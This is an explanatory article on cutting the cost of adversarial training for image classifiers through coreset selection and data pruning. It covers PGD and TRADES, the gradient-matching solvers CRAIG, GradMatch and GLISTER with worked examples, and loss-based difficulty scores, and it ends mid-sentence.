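# Coreset selection and data pruning for efficient adversarial training

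## Why is adversarial training expensive, and what can a smaller training set save?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, most often a neural network that sorts images into categories, to keep its output the same when an attacker makes small changes to an input. In every pass through the training set, the procedure generates a new attack on each image and then updates the model on the attacked version. These attacks make adversarial training take several times as much computation as ordinary training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put the figure at 5 to 10 times in *Less is More*, and Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) cite a figure of up to 30 times in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*. Coreset selection and data pruning aim to reduce this computation by running the attacks on only part of the training set.

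### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes work. The model multiplies an input of n values by n weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who changes every value by a small amount ε, each in the direction set by the sign of its weight, shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n, so it can be large for an image, which has thousands of values. Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked images after ordinary training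 and 17.9% after adversarial training.

The perturbation limit is written ε, and any claim of robustness holds only up to a stated ε. Most work on pruning uses the ℓ∞ norm, under which no single value may change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the usual limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 8.

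Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an image with label y from the data distribution 𝒟, L is the loss, and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations δ within the limit ε. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. In practice, an average over the training set replaces the expectation, and the attack solves the inner maximization only approximately.

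Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it nests the search for attacks inside the training of the model. The worst perturbation of an image depends on the model's parameters θ, which change with every update, so the attacks can't be computed once and stored. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, identify this repeated construction of attacks as the main bottleneck of robust training.

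### FGSM, PGD and TRADES

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α. After each step it projects the result back into the allowed region, an operation written Π:

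$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 within a limit of 8. To support their choice of PGD empirically, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would seldom do much more damage. In the same experiments, networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. Later work made single-step training effective by starting the attack from a random point inside the allowed region, but Dolatabadi and colleagues note that this training can still suffer "catastrophic overfitting", in which robust accuracy suddenly drops to zero.

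TRADES changes the training loss and leaves the attack machinery in place. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began from the fact that a model can fail under attack in two ways. Either it misclassifies the clean image already (natural error), or it classifies the clean image correctly but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can push it across (boundary error). Robust error is the sum of the two. For a classifier f with many classes, the resulting loss is

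$$L\big(f(x),y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{x'} L\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$$

with x′ restricted to the neighbourhood of x. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any difference between the outputs on the clean and the attacked image, and λ sets the balance. Since TRADES still solves an inner maximization for every image, it has the same cost problem as training on PGD examples.

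### Why the choice of attack matters for the score

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack, and is hard to interpret without the name of the attack. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

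Even a long PGD attack can overstate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss used in standard PGD. As the model becomes very confident, the gradient of this loss shrinks until floating-point arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to step in. Multiplying a model's raw outputs by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the model's decisions.

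Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the model's outputs are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models, leaving aside defences that rely on randomness, and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. The published TRADES model fell from 56.4% to 53.1%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. It became a common measure of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack accuracy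 for each defence it covers, and it covered more than 120 when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it.

The choice of attack can change how much robustness pruning appears to lose. In one comparison by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, training on 30% of the images lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 points under PGD and by 7.5 points under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have understated the loss by 1.7 points.

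### The cost model

Kaufmann and colleagues give the run time of adversarial training as O(NME), where N is the number of passes through the network for each example, M is the number of examples, and E is the number of epochs (rounds through the training data). Each pass consists of running an image forward through the network and computing gradients backward.

Adversarial training with a 10-step PGD attack takes eleven passes per image, ten for the attack and one to update the model. With 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, an epoch takes 550,000 passes and 100 epochs take 55 million. Ordinary training takes one pass per image, or 5 million in total. Halving the number of images would reduce the total for adversarial training to 27.5 million.

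Halving the epochs would give the same saving, because the formula multiplies the number of images by the number of epochs. To show that its selection rule helps, a pruning method therefore has to outperform shorter training that uses the same amount of computation. Replacing 10-step PGD with a single-step attack saves more than halving either the images or the epochs, because it cuts the passes per image from eleven to two and brings the full run down to 10 million. The reductions also multiply, so a single-step attack on half the images takes 5 million passes, as many as ordinary training on the whole set. But pruning then removes only 5 million passes, compared with 27.5 million in the PGD run, so any fixed amount of computation spent choosing the images offsets a larger share of the saving.

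Actual run times roughly follow the formula. With single-step training, Kaufmann and colleagues measured about 30 minutes on all of CIFAR-10 and about 18 minutes on half of it. This is a saving of 40%, compared with the 50% that the product alone predicts. Their runs used every image for the first epochs, which presumably explains part of the difference.

### Three ways to attack fewer images

A coreset, in the definition that Dolatabadi and colleagues use, is a subset S of the training data together with weights γ, chosen to minimize some criterion C(S, γ) that measures how badly the weighted subset stands in for the whole. Adversarial training then runs on the weighted loss

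$$\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j \max_{\tilde{x}_j} L(\theta;\tilde{x}_j)$$

where x̃ⱼ is the attacked version of image j. A weight above one lets an image speak for several similar ones that the selection left out. A common criterion is how closely the subset's gradient matches that of the full set. Data pruning is the looser term and covers any removal of examples, weighted or not, including removal at random. Usage is not tidy: Li and colleagues call their method data pruning although it goes back to the full training set every 20 epochs to choose again. The more useful distinction is what happens to the images outside the subset.

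Static pruning removes images permanently. Kaufmann and colleagues remove a fixed proportion once, at epoch 3. In the worked example, removing half the images at the start of epoch 3 gives two full epochs and 98 half-sized ones, or 28.05 million passes. This is the simplest design, and random selection adds almost no computation. However, a poor choice can't be corrected later, and a rule that selects images by their losses has to use losses from a barely trained model. Waiting longer seems to help little, at least when the choice is random. Kaufmann and colleagues tried later epochs and saw no significant gain in robustness. They had expected this because networks tend to forget features of data that they no longer train on.

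Refreshing the subset during training gives every image another chance to be selected. Every few epochs (the selection interval), the procedure uses the current model to choose again from the full training set, often after a warm start, an initial period of training on all the data. Over a whole run the model may train on far more than half the images, depending on how much successive subsets overlap. In the method of Dolatabadi and colleagues, each round of selection takes roughly as much computation as one full epoch, because it must attack the entire training set to compare gradients on attacked images. Five rounds would add 2.75 million passes to the 27.5 million of the worked example. Selecting at every epoch would add 55 million, bringing the total to one and a half times that of adversarial training on the full set.

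Selective perturbation keeps every image in training but attacks only some of them. If half the images receive the 10-step attack and the others go in clean, an epoch takes 25,000 × 11 + 25,000 × 1 = 300,000 passes, and the run takes 30 million. The model still learns the categories from the whole dataset, but it learns to resist perturbation only from the attacked half. Bullet-Train, which Li and colleagues combine with their own method, is similar. It sorts training images into those the model gets wrong even without an attack, those it gets wrong only under attack, and those it gets right either way, then varies the amount of computation by group.

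| Training run | Passes | Share of full cost | Images the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images attacked, 100 epochs | 55 million | 100% | All, attacked |
| All images attacked, 50 epochs | 27.5 million | 50% | All, attacked, for half as long |
| Static pruning to half at epoch 3 | 28.05 million | 51% | The same half after epoch 2 |
| Refreshed half, five selections | 30.25 million | 55% | A changing half |
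| Selective perturbation of half | 30 million | 55% | All, half of them attacked |

These counts exclude the work of scoring images or solving the selection problem. With a 10-step attack and half the images, the three designs differ by no more than about four percentage points in computation, so the choice between them depends mainly on how much accuracy each preserves.

### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting can make comparisons of accuracy misleading. In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely harms test accuracy, but in adversarial training it often does. Past a certain point, the robust loss keeps falling on the training set while it rises on test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) described and named this effect. Its CIFAR-10 model reached a robust accuracy of 56.8% under 10-step PGD shortly after the first learning-rate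 cut at epoch 100, but fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The same pattern appeared on three other image datasets and with TRADES, and stopping early was enough to bring plain PGD training level with the published TRADES result. The decline is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting in single-step training.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that large networks can have almost no error on attacked training data and still generalize well to new data, under conditions on the quality and separation of the data and the size of the perturbation. However, standard training does not reliably find such networks.

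Rice and colleagues' model lost 8.2 points between its best epoch and its last, which is as large as many of the losses that pruning causes. Comparing a pruned model at its best epoch with a full-data model at its last could therefore hide the accuracy lost to pruning. The length of the run can also affect the comparison. When Li and colleagues increased TRADES training on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 200 epochs, AutoAttack accuracy on the full data fell from 49.1% to 47.5%, as expected from robust overfitting, while one of their pruned models rose from 41.6% to 42.4%. The gap shrank from 7.5 points to 5.1, and about two thirds of that improvement came from the full-data model getting worse.

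## How does gradient matching choose the subset?

Gradient matching chooses each new subset using the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, a vector with one entry per parameter. Each step of gradient descent moves the model a short way against this gradient, and the training images influence the step only through the sum of their gradients. A subset whose weighted gradients had the same sum would therefore move the model exactly as the full training set does, and the attacks would have to run on far fewer images.

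This idea comes from work on ordinary training. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2021) applied it to adversarial training, and a longer journal article by Dolatabadi and colleagues later added a convergence bound.

### The objective

Let V be the full training set, and let Φᵢ(θ) be the loss on image i under the worst perturbation within the limit ε. Gradient matching looks for a subset S of a given size, and a weight γⱼ for each image in it, that solve

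$$\min_{S\subseteq V,\;\gamma}\;\Big\|\sum_{i\in V}\nabla_\theta \Phi_i(\theta)\;-\;\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\,\nabla_\theta \Phi_j(\theta)\Big\|$$

The first sum is the training gradient over all the images, and the second is the training gradient over the weighted subset. The gradient error is the length of the difference between them.

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for tens of thousands of images. Practical methods approximate it in two stages. They first compute a gradient for each image, then use a greedy solver to add images to the subset one at a time based on those gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues changed only the first stage, by computing the gradients on attacked images. Any solver designed for ordinary training can then select the subset.

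Matching adversarial gradients instead of clean ones matters because the two can differ greatly. When a model classifies a clean image correctly and confidently, the loss and its gradient are close to zero. The same image may still be easy to attack, in which case its adversarial gradient is large. A subset chosen to match clean gradients could leave out many such images with little increase in matching error, even though they are the ones that can still make the model more robust.

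### Danskin's theorem and the gradient of the worst case

Φᵢ is a maximum over perturbations, and the perturbation that attains this maximum depends on θ. Computing the gradient of Φᵢ might therefore seem harder than computing an ordinary gradient, requiring us to work out how the attack would change with every parameter of the model.

Danskin's theorem removes this step. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, δ) over the allowed perturbations δ. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

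$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*)$$

One can find the worst perturbation, δ*, hold it fixed, and take the ordinary gradient at the attacked input. This works because δ* already maximizes the loss within the perturbation limit, so a tiny shift in δ* either leaves the loss unchanged to first order or would exceed that limit.

The loss L(θ, δ) = θδ, with δ between −ε and ε, is a simple example. For positive θ, the worst perturbation is ε, so the maximum loss is εθ, which has slope ε. Differentiating θδ with δ fixed at ε gives the same slope. For any θ, the maximum is ε|θ|, which has a kink and therefore no gradient at θ = 0, where all perturbations give the same loss. When several perturbations maximize the loss, Danskin's theorem gives only directional derivatives. The slope of the maximum in a given direction is the largest slope that any of those perturbations gives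 in that direction.

Real networks break the theorem's conditions in two ways, as Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem requires gradients that vary continuously, but common components such as the ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero) have gradients that jump. More seriously, nobody can find the exact worst perturbation for a deep network, because the loss has many local maxima, so the method uses whatever perturbation PGD finds. Two perturbations could have almost the same loss but quite different parameter gradients, so a nearly optimal attack does not guarantee a nearly correct gradient.

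This approximation probably harms the selection less than it first appears to, though how much is unclear. Ordinary PGD adversarial training makes the same approximation at every update. If selection uses the same attack as training, the solver matches the gradient that training would have followed, whether or not it is the true worst-case gradient.

The second term of the TRADES loss compares the output on the attacked image with the output on the clean image, and both outputs depend on θ. With the perturbation held fixed, the chain rule gives the gradient of this term as the sum of two parts. One part comes from differentiating through the attacked output while treating the clean output as a constant, and the other comes from doing the reverse. Adding the gradient of the clean loss gives the full TRADES gradient for the image.

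### What the convergence bound guarantees

The theoretical case for making the gradient error small comes from a bound that Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-Match*, proved for ordinary training and Dolatabadi and colleagues extended to the adversarial loss. Suppose that the loss is convex in θ, that its gradient for any one image is never longer than σ (the Lipschitz condition), and that the parameters never lie further than Δ from the optimum θ*. Let L(θ) be the adversarial loss over the full training set, let Γₜ be the gradient error at epoch t, and let Γ̄ be the average of these errors over the run. After T epochs of gradient descent with learning rate Δ/(σ√T),

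$$\min_{0\le t<T} L(\theta_t)\;\le\;L(\theta^*)+\Delta\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}+\bar{\Gamma}\Big)$$

The left side is the loss at the best epoch, and the bound limits how far it can exceed the lowest possible loss, L(θ*). The first term in the brackets remains even with the full training set, and it halves when the number of epochs quadruples. The second term is the average gradient error, which longer training does not shrink. If the error stays constant at c, the limit on the excess loss never falls below Δc, however long training runs.

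The proof tracks the squared distance between the current parameters and the optimum. It writes the subset's gradient as the full gradient plus an error. By convexity, following the full gradient moves the parameters closer to the optimum by an amount that depends on the current excess loss. The error can undo at most ΔΓₜ of this progress. Summing over all epochs cancels the intermediate distances and leaves the bound.

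The last step of the proof replaces each gradient error with its length, as if the error always pushed the model in the most harmful direction. This simplification matters when comparing careful selection with random selection. Suppose training draws a new random subset at each step, with equal weights and without regard to the current parameters. Any single subset has the wrong gradient, but the errors average to zero. The same proof then gives an expected excess loss of at most Δσ/√T with no error term, which is the guarantee for training on all the data. So the theorem supports keeping the gradient error small when training uses one subset for many epochs, but it gives no reason to prefer a carefully chosen subset to a random one that is redrawn at each step.

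The theorem has other limits when applied to neural networks. Their losses are not convex, and they are usually trained on small batches, whereas the theorem assumes full gradient descent. For ordinary training, Killamsetty and colleagues extend the result to stochastic gradient descent, where it holds in expectation. The adversarial version also assumes an attack that finds the true maximum. The bound concerns the loss on the training set, so it does not protect against robust overfitting, and even a subset with zero gradient error would overfit just as the full set does.

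The 2025 survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* draws a similar conclusion about gradient matching in general. The subset is chosen to move the model in about the same direction as the full training set would, so any benefit for new data is indirect and depends on how closely training gradients track performance on held-out data.

### CRAIG: covering the gradients

To illustrate the solvers, suppose a model has only two parameters and four attacked images have gradients (3, 0), (2, 1), (0, 2) and (1, −1). The full gradient is their sum, (6, 2), and the subset may contain two images.

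CRAIG, which Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, introduced for ordinary training, treats the problem as one of coverage. It assigns each image in the training set to the member of the subset with the closest gradient, and it gives each member a weight equal to the number of images assigned to it, counting itself. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between the gradients of images i and j, the triangle inequality gives

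$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in V} g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j g_j\Big\|\;\le\;\sum_{i\in V}\min_{j\in S} d_{ij}$$

where gᵢ is the gradient of image i. CRAIG minimizes the right side. The reduction in this total distance is a submodular function, meaning that the benefit of adding an image can only shrink as the subset grows. This property makes a greedy algorithm effective. The algorithm begins with an empty subset, adds whichever image lowers the total distance most, and repeats until the distance falls below a tolerance or the subset reaches its allowed size. In the version with a tolerance, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues cite a classical guarantee that the greedy subset exceeds the smallest adequate one by at most a logarithmic factor.

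In the example, CRAIG first picks (2, 1), the most central gradient, at a total distance of 5.89 from the others. Adding either (0, 2) or (1, −1) lowers the total to 3.65, so CRAIG ranks the two options equally. In both cases (2, 1) represents three images and the second pick represents only itself. With (0, 2) the weighted sum is (6, 5) and the gradient error is 3, while with (1, −1) the sum is (7, 2) and the error is only 1. CRAIG misses this difference because it minimizes only the bound of 3.65, which holds for both pairs. The bound adds up distances without accounting for errors in opposite directions, which cancel.

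Mirzasoleiman and colleagues originally defined dᵢⱼ as the largest distance between two gradients over all possible parameter values. For logistic regression and some other convex problems, the distance between the inputs bounds dᵢⱼ, so they could choose the subset once, before training began. Deep networks have no such bound, so for adversarial training, Dolatabadi and colleagues compute the gradients at the current parameters and repeat the selection as the model changes.

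### GradMatch: orthogonal matching pursuit

GradMatch, the method of Killamsetty and colleagues, works on the gradient error directly. Its solver is orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm from signal processing. The algorithm keeps track of the residual, which is the part of the full gradient that the weighted subset has not yet reproduced. At the start, the residual is the whole gradient. *PICore* (2025) sets out the loop for a version with non-negative weights:

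1. Compute the inner product of each remaining image's gradient with the residual, and pick the image for which it is largest.
2. Refit the weights of all the images picked so far by least squares, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the full gradient.
3. Subtract this weighted sum from the full gradient to obtain the new residual, and repeat until the subset has k images.

The second step distinguishes orthogonal matching pursuit from simpler greedy methods. It can reduce the weight of an early pick when a later one better matches part of the gradient that the early pick was approximating.

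| Gradient | Inner product with (6, 2) | Inner product with the new residual (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 18 | already picked |
| (2, 1) | 14 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 4 | −2 |

The first pick is (3, 0). Its best weight is 2, which gives (6, 0) and leaves a residual of (0, 2). The second pick is (0, 2), and refitting gives the weights 2 and 1. The weighted sum, 2 × (3, 0) + 1 × (0, 2), equals the target (6, 2), so the gradient error is zero.

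A random pair does much worse if each image counts double to make up for the two missing images. The six possible pairs then have errors between 2 and 4.47, averaging 3.5, while the full gradient has length 6.3. With equal weights, the pair GradMatch picked would have an error of 2. In this example, the fitted weights therefore matter as much as the choice of images.

In the example, (2, 1) is closer in direction to (6, 2) than (3, 0) is, but (3, 0) has the larger inner product with (6, 2) because it is longer. Matching pursuit in this form also favours large gradients on real data, where they usually belong to images with a high loss. The example makes an exact match too easy because it has only two parameters. With fitted non-negative weights, four of the six pairs would reach an error of zero.

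The second problem remains in larger models. Selection usually uses only the gradient of a network's last layer. For a ResNet-18, the image classifier in many of these experiments, that gradient has 5,130 entries on CIFAR-10. Carathéodory's theorem implies that some subset of at most 5,130 images, about a tenth of the training set, can match the total gradient exactly with non-negative weights. Greedy selection may not find this subset, but the result suggests that a small error at the moment of selection is weak evidence of a good subset. It matters more whether the match extends to the other layers and lasts as the model changes.

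Allowing negative weights would make matching even easier, but if an image had a negative weight, training would favor a higher loss on that image, which makes little sense as a goal. The solver that Dolatabadi and colleagues list picks the largest inner product in absolute value and does not explicitly exclude negative weights, whereas the version in *PICore* explicitly excludes them.

Large positive weights are also risky because they could let a single image dominate the updates. To discourage them, GradMatch adds a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. If the solver minimizes the squared error plus this penalty with λ = 1, the weights in the example fall from 2 and 1 to 1.8 and 0.8, and the error rises from zero to 0.72. The penalty makes the gradient match less accurate at the current parameters, but it is meant to produce a subset that depends less on any one image.

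GradMatch can also change the length of the training step. The convergence proof for the adversarial case scales the weights to sum to 1. CRAIG's weights always sum to the number of images, so dividing by that number satisfies the condition and gives the same scale as the average loss. GradMatch's weights can have any sum. In the example they add up to 3, and dividing by 3 gives a gradient of (2, 0.67). This has the same direction as the average over the four images, (1.5, 0.5), but makes the step a third longer.

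GradMatch minimizes the gradient error itself, while CRAIG minimizes only an upper bound on it. Killamsetty and colleagues argue that this gives GradMatch the tighter convergence guarantee. The practical difference seems small in adversarial training. In most of Dolatabadi and colleagues' comparisons, the two methods' robust accuracies are within about a percentage point of each other.

### Adv-GLISTER: choosing for a validation set

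If the aim is robustness on new images, it may make more sense to choose the subset for that purpose. Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, in *GLISTER*, did this for ordinary training by selecting images that lower the loss on a separate validation set. Li and colleagues adapted the method to adversarial training as Adv-GLISTER, alongside Adv-GRAD-MATCH, their own adversarial version of GradMatch. With H as the held-out validation set, Adv-GLISTER solves

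$$\min_{S\subseteq V,\;|S|=k}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in H}\;\max_{\delta} L\big(\theta_S,\,x+\delta,\,y\big)$$

where θ_S stands for the parameters that result from adversarial training on S. The problem has two levels. Judging a subset requires training a model on it, attacking the validation images with that model and adding up the losses, and an exact solution would repeat this for each candidate subset.

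Doing so would take too much computation, so in practice the two levels alternate. *Data Efficient Subset Training with Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how the original GLISTER trains the model for a while on the current subset, then holds the parameters fixed and looks for a better subset. *Speeding up NAS with Adaptive Subset Selection* (2022) describes this search as greedy, using a Taylor approximation to estimate how each image would affect the validation loss.

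The approximation follows from replacing training with a single gradient step with learning rate η. Adding image j to the subset then moves the parameters by −ηgⱼ. This changes the attacked validation loss, whose gradient is h, by about −η times the inner product of gⱼ and h. The most useful image is therefore the one with the largest inner product.

In the example with four images, suppose h is (1, 3). The inner products are 3 for (3, 0), 5 for (2, 1), 6 for (0, 2) and −2 for (1, −1). The two best images are therefore (0, 2) and (2, 1), and training on (1, −1) should raise the validation loss. GradMatch's pair included (3, 0), which now comes third because reducing the validation loss requires more movement along the second parameter than reducing the training loss does.

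GradMatch also ranks images by an inner product, but it updates the residual after each pick, which lowers the scores of near-duplicates of that pick. GLISTER updates its ranking only when it recomputes the Taylor approximation, at an interval the user sets. Between updates, two near-identical images can both score highly. Adding a term that rewards coverage of the whole dataset, like the one CRAIG maximizes, can counteract this.

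Li and colleagues reserve 10% of the training data for the validation set, which removes 5,000 images from training on CIFAR-10. Because of robust overfitting, researchers also often use held-out images to decide when to stop adversarial training. A validation set that has already guided the choice of training data no longer gives an independent estimate of robustness, so they would need a second held-out set for this.

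Killamsetty and colleagues also offer a variant of GradMatch that matches the gradient of the validation set. They recommend it when some classes have far fewer training images than others. GLISTER uses validation data too, but it looks for the images that reduce the validation loss most rather than matching a gradient.

### The full training loop and its shortcuts

Adversarial training with gradient matching, in the form that Dolatabadi and colleagues use, combines these pieces as follows:

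1. Begin with a warm start on the full training set.
2. At a selection epoch, divide the full set into batches and attack every image using the current model.
3. Compute the last-layer gradient of the adversarial loss for each batch.
4. Run CRAIG or GradMatch on these gradients to obtain a set of batches and their weights.
5. Train on the chosen images with the weighted loss, attacking them afresh at each epoch, until the next selection.

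Most of these steps contain a shortcut that saves computation at the price of a less faithful match.

**Selecting every few epochs.** Each selection requires attacking the full training set, so frequent selection would cancel much of the saving. This is less of a problem in ordinary training, where one forward pass per image provides almost everything the solver needs. On CIFAR-10, Dolatabadi and colleagues usually select every 20 epochs. With 25,000 images in batches of 128, the model goes through about 3,900 updates between selections, but the subset matches the full gradient only at the parameters used for selection. The convergence bound depends on the gradient error at every update, while the solver controls it only at the first. *KAKURENBO* (2023), which proposes a rival method for ordinary training, criticizes GradMatch for selecting infrequently, because the model can learn only from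 the same limited set of images between selections.

In some of their runs, Dolatabadi and colleagues train with a 10-step attack but select with a single step. This reduces selection from about eleven passes per image to two, but the solver then matches gradients for weaker attacks than the model will face in training. For the PGD runs on CIFAR-10, the published settings give a step size of 1.25/255 and no separate value for selection. If selection used this step from the clean image, it moved each colour value by less than a sixth of the permitted 8/255. Images on which only a strong attack succeeds would then look safer than they are.

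**Using only the last layer.** A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. Storing a full gradient for each of 50,000 images would take roughly 2.2 terabytes, compared with about 1 gigabyte for the last layer alone. The computation is also lighter. With the cross-entropy loss, the last-layer gradient of an image is

$$(p-y)\,z^{\top}$$

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y is a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and z is the vector of features that enters the last layer (the bias terms simply contribute p − y). A forward pass on the attacked image already produces both factors. The inner product of two such gradients is the product of two smaller inner products, one between the prediction errors and one between the features. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) exploits this structure to run matching pursuit inside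 each training batch at almost no extra cost, although, as its title indicates, the approach did not succeed.

The approximation can be inaccurate because it leaves out the layers that compute the features. Two attacked images might have similar features and prediction errors, and hence similar last-layer gradients, but require different changes to earlier layers. The solver would treat them as interchangeable. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that the estimate works well in practice and cite its success in ordinary training, but they do not report how closely it matches the full gradient for attacked images.

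**Selecting whole batches.** Dividing CIFAR-10 into batches of 20 gives the solver 2,500 candidates instead of 50,000. Keeping half the data then takes 1,250 picks instead of 25,000, which greatly reduces computation because matching pursuit refits its weights after each pick. For CRAIG, the number of pairwise distances falls by a factor of 400. But the solver has to accept or reject all 20 images in a batch together and give them the same weight.

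If batches form at random, their average gradients become more alike as the batch size grows, because differences between individual images average out. Dolatabadi and colleagues used batches of 20 images for their ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, but 128 for the larger WideResNet-28-10. Moving from 20 to 128 shrinks the typical difference between random batches by a factor of about 2.5, so selection becomes more like picking batches at random. *KAKURENBO* argues that the batch version of GradMatch works only with small batches. It also calls GradMatch impractical for training across many machines, because the machines would have to exchange gradients at each selection.

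Selection relies on the current model's gradients, which are poor guides early in training. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore train on the full set for the first epochs, a phase called the warm start. They found that a longer warm start generally helped, although the results were not very sensitive to its length. The theory offers little support for placing the full-data epochs first. When the loss is strongly convex (curved upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction), the second version of their bound multiplies the gradient error at epoch t by a factor proportional to t, so the early errors that a warm start eliminates count least.

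The warm start also takes up a large share of the run. The pseudocode sets its length by multiplying a planned number of epochs by the subset fraction, so 30 epochs on all the images replace 60 epochs on half of them, which take the same amount of computation. The 100-epoch TRADES run on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 had a warm start of 30 epochs and kept half the images. Training on the subset for the remaining 70 epochs would have brought the total to at least 65% of the computation of full training, but the run took only 52% of the time of full training. This fits a schedule of 30 epochs on the full set and about 40 on the selected half. If that reading is correct, around 60% of the training computation went to the full dataset, and the choice of subset could influence only the rest.

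## Should the easy examples be dropped or the hard ones?

Gradient matching evaluates a subset as a whole. A simpler approach scores each image by difficulty, sorts the training set by score and removes images from one end. Sorting takes almost no computation. However, an image's score does not depend on which other images remain, so two near-duplicates will usually be kept or removed together. Sorting also doesn't determine which end to cut, and research on adversarial training has produced opposite answers.

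### Loss, misclassification and margin

The simplest score is the loss of the current model on the image:

$$\ell(x)=L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Setting δ to zero gives the loss on the clean image. With cross-entropy, the loss is 0.11 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives a probability of 0.1. Scoring all of CIFAR-10 without attacks takes 50,000 forward passes, less than 0.1% of the 55 million passes in the earlier example of 10-step training. Scoring it under the 10-step attack takes about 1%. Training already computes the attacked losses, so a program can record them during an ordinary epoch without any extra passes.

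A single loss depends heavily on when the program records it. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, instead counted how often the model classifies the attacked image correctly over a whole training run:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\Big|\big\{t\in\{1,\dots,T\}:\; f_t(x+\delta)=y\big\}\Big|$$

Here f_t is the classifier at epoch t and T is the number of epochs. They call this quantity learning stability. An image with a stability of 0.3 in a 100-epoch run fooled the model in 70 epochs.

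Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, averaged the attacked loss over all epochs and turned the average into a rank. If L̄(x) is that average and x̃ is an image drawn at random from the training set, then

$$d(x)=P\big(\bar L(x)<\bar L(\tilde x)\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(\bar L(x)=\bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

The easiest images score close to 1 and the hardest close to 0, the reverse of what one might expect from a difficulty measure.

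Both scores require a complete adversarial training run before the pruned run can begin. In the worked example, that run takes 55 million passes, and removing 40% of the images then saves at most 22 million. A single model would therefore take much longer to train with pruning than without it. Pruning could still save passes overall if several later runs used the same ranking. Dong and colleagues found similar rankings across random initializations, training lengths, training methods and network architectures, and Liu and colleagues report that architecture and training length hardly affect theirs. If each pruned run saved 22 million passes, the total saved would exceed the 55 million spent on scoring by the third run. Dong and colleagues combined several scoring runs to get a more accurate ranking, so their method would need more pruned runs to produce a net saving.

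Margin is the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct answer:

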